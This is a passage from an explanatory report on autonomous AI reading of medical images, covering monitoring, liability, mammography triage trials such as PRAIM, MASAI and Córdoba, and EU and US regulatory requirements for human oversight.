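Another reply is that monitoring the whole system can find problems that no individual reviewer would see. One example is the missed effusions in very old women, a pattern that appears only when a hospital network combines its cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends tracking a model's accuracy over time and across patient groups, and how often people override it.

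Monitoring can also cover what happens after the diagnosis. *From model failure to system harm* gives the example of a threshold that detects more disease but produces more referrals than specialists can handle. Suppose a lower threshold sends 40 extra patients a week for a CT scan, and the hospital can scan only 30. The queue grows by ten a week and reaches 130 after three months, even though each referral looked sensible to the radiologist who approved it. The paper also recommends testing, before launch, how users respond when the model gives wrong advice or withholds advice.

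A hospital that controls which drugs its doctors can prescribe could treat AI tools in much the same way. epocrates reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest hospitals keep lists of approved AI tools, check each tool against local standards and keep tracking it after installation. Atiku and colleagues cite proposals to adapt the system for reporting drug side effects for AI. In that system, many scattered reports can reveal a problem that no single doctor could identify.

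Monitoring requires someone to establish the right answers for enough cases, and its results arrive too late to help a patient whose effusion the model missed today. Its advantages over case-by-case review are also largely theoretical so far. Atiku and colleagues describe their recommendations as proposals to test, not as interventions with proven benefits. A hospital has good reason to do both, because review can help the current patient but shouldn't be expected to find the patterns that monitoring finds.

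### Responsibility without control

Suppose the model has learned to rely on the letter L in the corner of the X-ray. One patient has an effusion, but the letter is missing from the film, so the model gives the effusion a probability of only 0.10 and drafts a report that calls the film normal. The radiologist, who has two minutes, signs the report, and the patient gets worse and sues.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that malpractice cases usually depend on whether a professional's actions fell below the accepted standard of care. An expert witness can study this one X-ray for as long as necessary and point to the fluid. The radiologist signed the report, and her decision is the easiest to fault, even though she didn't train the model, buy it or set the length of her list, and had no way of knowing about the letter.

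Giorgetti and colleagues warn that doctors can become a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term for people who absorb the blame for a machine's mistakes. Elish also calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and blaming the nearest person can likewise protect the companies and institutions behind the system.

Overruling the model carries a risk too. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound and an AI tool that marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document and defend her decision, and may be liable for the delayed diagnosis if the patient turns out to have cancer. Fear of blame may therefore push a doctor to accept an output she thinks is wrong, which defeats the purpose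 of having her check it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides responsibility according to what each party can control. Developers would define the intended use, document the model's limits and validate updates. Hospitals would handle purchasing, local testing, training, monitoring and incidents. Doctors would remain responsible for interpreting the output for the patient in front of them. Courts can already split liability among several parties, but Giorgetti and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh each party's contribution when AI is involved.

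How to divide the blame for the missed effusion would depend on facts that a signature doesn't show. If the fluid was obvious and the radiologist had enough time, much of the fault is hers. If the hospital left her too little time to check the drafts, it should bear a large share, and so should the developer if it knew about the letter and didn't disclose it.

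## Scans reported without a clinician, and what the law requires

In autonomous reading, a model's result is final for some examinations, and no clinician looks at those images. Those patients depend on where the developer set a threshold and on whether anybody notices when the model gets worse, rather than on how carefully a radiologist checks the output. Autonomous systems have been on sale for eye photographs in the United States since 2018 and for chest X-rays in Europe since 2022. A European certificate for screening mammograms followed in September 2026.

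### Choosing the mammograms that nobody reads

Breast screening is an obvious candidate for autonomous reading because two radiologists read each mammogram in many European programs, and around 97 percent of mammograms are normal, according to Vara, the Berlin company that holds the new certificate. The model scores how suspicious each mammogram looks. If the score is below a threshold, the software reports the mammogram as normal. Radiologists read the rest as before.

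Suppose a program screens 10,000 women, of whom 70 have cancer. If two radiologists read every scan, they would find 60 of the cancers. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, and the table shows invented results for three thresholds. A lost cancer is one that the radiologists would have found if they had read the scan.

| Reported as normal if the score is below | Mammograms nobody reads | Readings by radiologists | Lost cancers |
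|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous reading | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 14,000 | 1 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 2 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 20 saves 6,000 readings but leads to one more missed cancer. Raising it from 20 to 40 saves only 4,000 more and leads to three more missed cancers. Which of these is acceptable depends on what else the radiologists would do with their time and how much weight the program gives to one missed cancer, so calculation can't settle it.

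Accuracy is a poor guide to the choice when cancer is so rare, because someone who called all 10,000 mammograms normal without using a model would be right 99.3 percent of the time.

If a screening program finds more cancers overall after it stops having radiologists read some mammograms, the gain comes from the mammograms they still read, for example because the model marks suspicious areas for them. Leaving a mammogram unread can't help find a cancer that a radiologist would have missed. The women who benefit are therefore different from those whose cancers are missed because no radiologist read their mammograms.

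### Monitoring and the return to full reading

A threshold that works in one place may not work in another, or in the same place a year later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a study of Google's mammography model in England's National Health Service. The study included a live test on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, in which the model's output did not affect patients' care. The data from the live test differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

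A software update can have the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1 percent. A hospital that left mammograms scoring below 10 unread would miss 6.5 percent of those cancers with the newer version and 12.9 percent with the older one.

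According to Vara, its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks each site's threshold, changes in the mammography machines, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall (calling women back for more tests). If a signal goes outside its set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every scan.

Some of these signals appear much faster than others. Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a year, about 200 a week, and the model usually reports 60 percent of scans as normal. If a new machine raises this to 75 percent, the weekly count of normal reports rises from about 120 to 150. That is far more than chance would explain, so the site would know within about a week.

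Missed cancers are harder to detect. Suppose the number missed at the same site rises from 2 a year to 10, so radiologists find 50 cancers instead of 58. Chance alone typically changes such a count by seven or eight from year to year. If a radiologist read a random tenth of the unread mammograms, they would find only about one of the ten missed cancers. Most would appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Pooling data from many sites would help if the problem affects all of them, but a fault at a single site could take years to show up in cancer figures.

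### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, was the first autonomous system in diagnostic imaging. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without an eye doctor looking at the photographs first.

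In the trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent for more-than-mild disease. If 200 of 1,000 patients had such disease, the system would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 of the other 800. These error rates would be hard to accept in a replacement for a specialist, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and for them the alternative is no test. A specialist examines everyone the system refers, which corrects its false alarms, and repeating the test each year gives the system another chance to detect disease it missed.

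ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a narrower role. It reports only chest X-rays without abnormalities, and a radiologist reads the rest. It received European certification in 2022. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* calls it the first approved imaging product to make diagnoses autonomously, although IDx-DR had done so in the United States four years earlier.

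A hospital that installs ChestLink first runs the software on past X-rays and reports from its archive, sometimes covering a couple of years, to estimate how many normal X-rays ChestLink can identify with high certainty. Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15 to 40 percent of daily reporting. The range is wide partly because hospitals see different patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) cites studies in which the share of chest X-rays showing disease ranged from 1 to 20 percent.

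The accuracy figures come from Oxipit and don't quite agree. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* repeats the company's report of more than 500,000 X-rays in pilot use, with 99 percent sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. Sorainen, Oxipit's law firm, gives the sensitivity as 99.9 percent. Out of 1,000 abnormal X-rays, the software would miss ten at the lower figure and one at the higher.

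Oxipit (2022) announced in a press release that ChestLink had missed no critical findings in a "real-world clinical test". The test used 9,579 stored X-rays from primary care in the Finnish city of Oulu, taken in 2019 and 2020, so no patient's care depended on the result. It also showed how uncertain the reference standard can be, since 4,451 of the X-rays were normal according to the original reports, but a panel that reread them judged 4,644 to be normal.

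It is unclear how widely hospitals use the autonomous mode. Sorainen reports that in February 2025 Unilabs, a large European diagnostics company, chose Oxipit's products for its chest X-rays. But Oxipit also sells ChestEye, which detects 75 findings on chest X-rays, and nothing in the announcement shows that Unilabs lets ChestLink report without a radiologist. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, the medical imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

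### Vara's certificate for mammograms

Vara's certificate covers what the company calls autonomous triage. The software can report a clearly normal mammogram without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate applies only to organised population screening, not to women who come to a clinic with a lump or other symptom (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). An earlier Vara certificate covers independent second reading, in which the model replaces one of two readers and a radiologist still sees every mammogram.

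Both the claim that this is the first certificate of its kind for breast imaging and the description of how ATMON works come from Vara. Constantin points out that Vara's best-known study tested a different mode of use, and that the company gives different figures for its market share in different documents. Vara reports that its software runs more than 50 percent of Germany's screening program in its press release, and more than 60 percent in its longer account.

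Vara does not name any screening program that uses the autonomous mode, and writes that programs will not adopt it "tomorrow". The mode is available throughout Europe, but whether a program can use it depends on national guidelines. Germany's binding guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, so a certificate alone doesn't allow a German site to stop double reading.

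Radiologists helped train Vara's models by drawing outlines on more than 200,000 images, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Autonomous triage therefore uses a model without clinicians, even though clinicians helped to develop it.

### PRAIM and its unread mammograms on paper

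Vara cites PRAIM, a study by Eisemann and colleagues, more than any other evidence. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Bunk is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer.

The software tagged mammograms that looked clearly normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious mammograms to be normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software.

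After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting an alert from the safety net.

The adjustment matters a great deal here because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, and they could already see the "normal" tag in their list. Some read the tagged mammograms with Vara's viewer, then switched to another viewer for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis with one that gives most weight to cases in which either viewer was about equally likely to be used. The unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4 without it, and the adjustment reversed the direction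 of that difference. A check with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect found almost no effect, which is reassuring, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7 percent less to read. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15.0 percent lower.

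The part of PRAIM closest to autonomous triage is a calculation. Radiologists looked at all the tagged mammograms and found cancer in 45 of 262,055, or 1.7 per 10,000. The true number must be higher, because the count leaves out cancers that the radiologists also missed. Those should show up in the follow-up after two to three years.

The radiologists may also have been less careful with mammograms that carried the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each one in Vara's viewer, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among tagged mammograms, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group. The two groups weren't comparable and the numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers), so this is only a hint of automation bias. If the bias was real, careful readers would have found more than these 45 cancers.

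### MASAI and the first reader

The Swedish trial MASAI was randomised, so its groups are easier to compare. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its main result for 105,915 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

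An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. By the end of the study, screening with AI had found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if the top of this interval was below 1.20, and it was.

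The data are consistent with fewer missed cancers, as Lund University reported in its headline, but also with a true increase of up to 18 percent. The evidence for better detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

MASAI is the best evidence that a program can drop the second radiologist for most women. It didn't directly test dropping the first, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The Capital Region of Denmark has used a similar arrangement since November 2021 (RSNA, *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*), and radiologists there also still read every mammogram.

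### The Córdoba trial

A Spanish trial came closer to testing a model alone. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. In one, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other, the software Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Those scoring 1 to 7 were counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's article of the same title gives the counts.

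| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found only by this strategy | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 15.2 percent more cancers with 63.6 percent less reading. It also recalled more women, and the increase was too large to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. Both increases occurred with ordinary mammograms, while detection and recall stayed about the same with tomosynthesis (3D mammography).

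Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed and standard reading found, 11 were in examinations that nobody would have read. That is 5.5 per 10,000 unread examinations, about three times the rate in PRAIM, though the software, the thresholds and the type of imaging differed. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations. The other 13 cancers scored high enough to reach radiologists, who didn't recall the women.

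*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favors the AI strategy. ScreenPoint also reports that in 10 of the 11 cases only one of the two radiologists had noticed the cancer, so a single reader might well have missed many of them.

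Every woman in the trial also had standard reading, so none relied on the model alone. This design makes it impossible to compare interval cancers between the two strategies. The trial can show which cancers the radiologists would have caught, but not how many both strategies missed. To find out, a program would have to assign some women to autonomous reading and follow them for at least two years, as MASAI did for single reading.

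Other studies also support triage, with similar limits. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 stored tomosynthesis examinations, which estimated that triage could cut human reading by about 70 percent and miss 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis that pooled several designs, including MASAI's, found that triage left cancer detection unchanged and reduced recalls by 11 percent. The detection results were so consistent partly because researchers in each study had chosen a threshold to keep the program's usual sensitivity. This shows that developers can find a suitable threshold for data they already have, but a new site has to find its own.

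### The dispute in New York

Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, told a conference in 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if the rules allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). He said AI was already better than people at spotting breast cancer. He proposed that AI read screening mammograms first and that radiologists see only the abnormal ones, and he expected major savings from this, according to Futurism, which cited a report in Radiology Business.

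Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He said administrators like Katz were confidently uninformed and easily fooled by AI companies, and that these companies' products were nowhere near able to provide patient care.

Katz's proposal resembles the AI strategy in Córdoba, so the results there give it some support. The NHS study of Google's model also partly supports his claim about accuracy. On 115,973 past mammograms, the model's sensitivity was 54.1 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist, and its specificity was about one point lower. Both sensitivities are low because the count included cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. But the study tested only one model, on stored images. Also, most American mammograms are read by one radiologist, so AI-first reading would remove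 the only human reader, while the European studies started with two.

Suhail is right that some patients would be harmed, because a system that leaves thousands of mammograms unread will miss some cancers a radiologist would have found. But ordinary reading also misses cancers, and in Córdoba it missed more. His objection is strongest against a hospital that would take the savings from unread mammograms without adopting the AI-supported double reading that found the extra cancers.

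Futurism cites the Stanford mirage study to support him, but that study tested vision-language models, so it provides little evidence about a classifier built and tested for mammograms.

### What European law requires

To sell an imaging model in the EU, a company needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs a diagnosis is in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes, and belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health. ChestLink and Vara's autonomous triage are both in class IIb. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the evidence before such a product goes on sale, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it afterwards.

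The regulation doesn't require a clinician to look at each image. A certificate covers only the intended use that the manufacturer states. Transpara, for example, is certified as an aid to physicians, and ScreenPoint Medical states that the certificate doesn't cover autonomous use, despite the results from Córdoba. The regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software. This is one reason much of what outsiders know about ChestLink and ATMON comes from their manufacturers.

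Article 14 of the AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to a degree that fits the risk and the system's autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, as all class IIb devices do.

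Vara reads this as a duty to keep a human "on the loop", and says in its press release that ATMON provides the oversight the Act will require. The text allows that reading. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match made by remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical images, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to require a check of each one.

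It is harder to say whether ATMON is enough. Returning a site to full reading is one way to stop the system, but the power to reverse an output is of little use when nobody opens the mammogram. Because ATMON is software, a person still has to receive its alerts and have the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to act on them. Vara's public description gives more detail about the signals than about the people who respond to them.

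Regulators have not had to settle this because the duty does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, and is a year later than the original Act set. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed, in a separate revision of the medical device rules, removing devices from the group to which the high-risk duties apply directly. Under that proposal, Article 14 would not bind a system like Vara's in its present form.

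### What American law requires

American device law has no counterpart to Article 14. The FDA authorises each device for a particular use, and that use determines whether a clinician must be involved. IDx-DR came through the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device with no earlier product to compare them with. The FDA attached conditions to this new category, including clinical performance data, training for users and a plan for changes in how the photographs are taken. It later cleared two more systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, for similar use.

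A company with another retinopathy system can take the easier 510(k) route because IDx-DR is a precedent. A company that wants to leave mammograms unread by a physician can't rely on IDx-DR in the same way, since the disease, the images and the consequences of a miss are different. Mammography products reach American hospitals as aids to a physician. ScreenPoint Medical says any autonomous use of Transpara is investigational and has no FDA clearance.

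Mammography also has its own federal rules, which apply to the clinic as well as the device. The Mammography Quality Standards Act requires that a qualified physician interpret each mammogram and that the written report carry that physician's name. Even if the FDA authorized software to read mammograms on its own, radiologists at Katz's hospitals would still have to read the ones it marked as normal, unless the government also changed the mammography rules.
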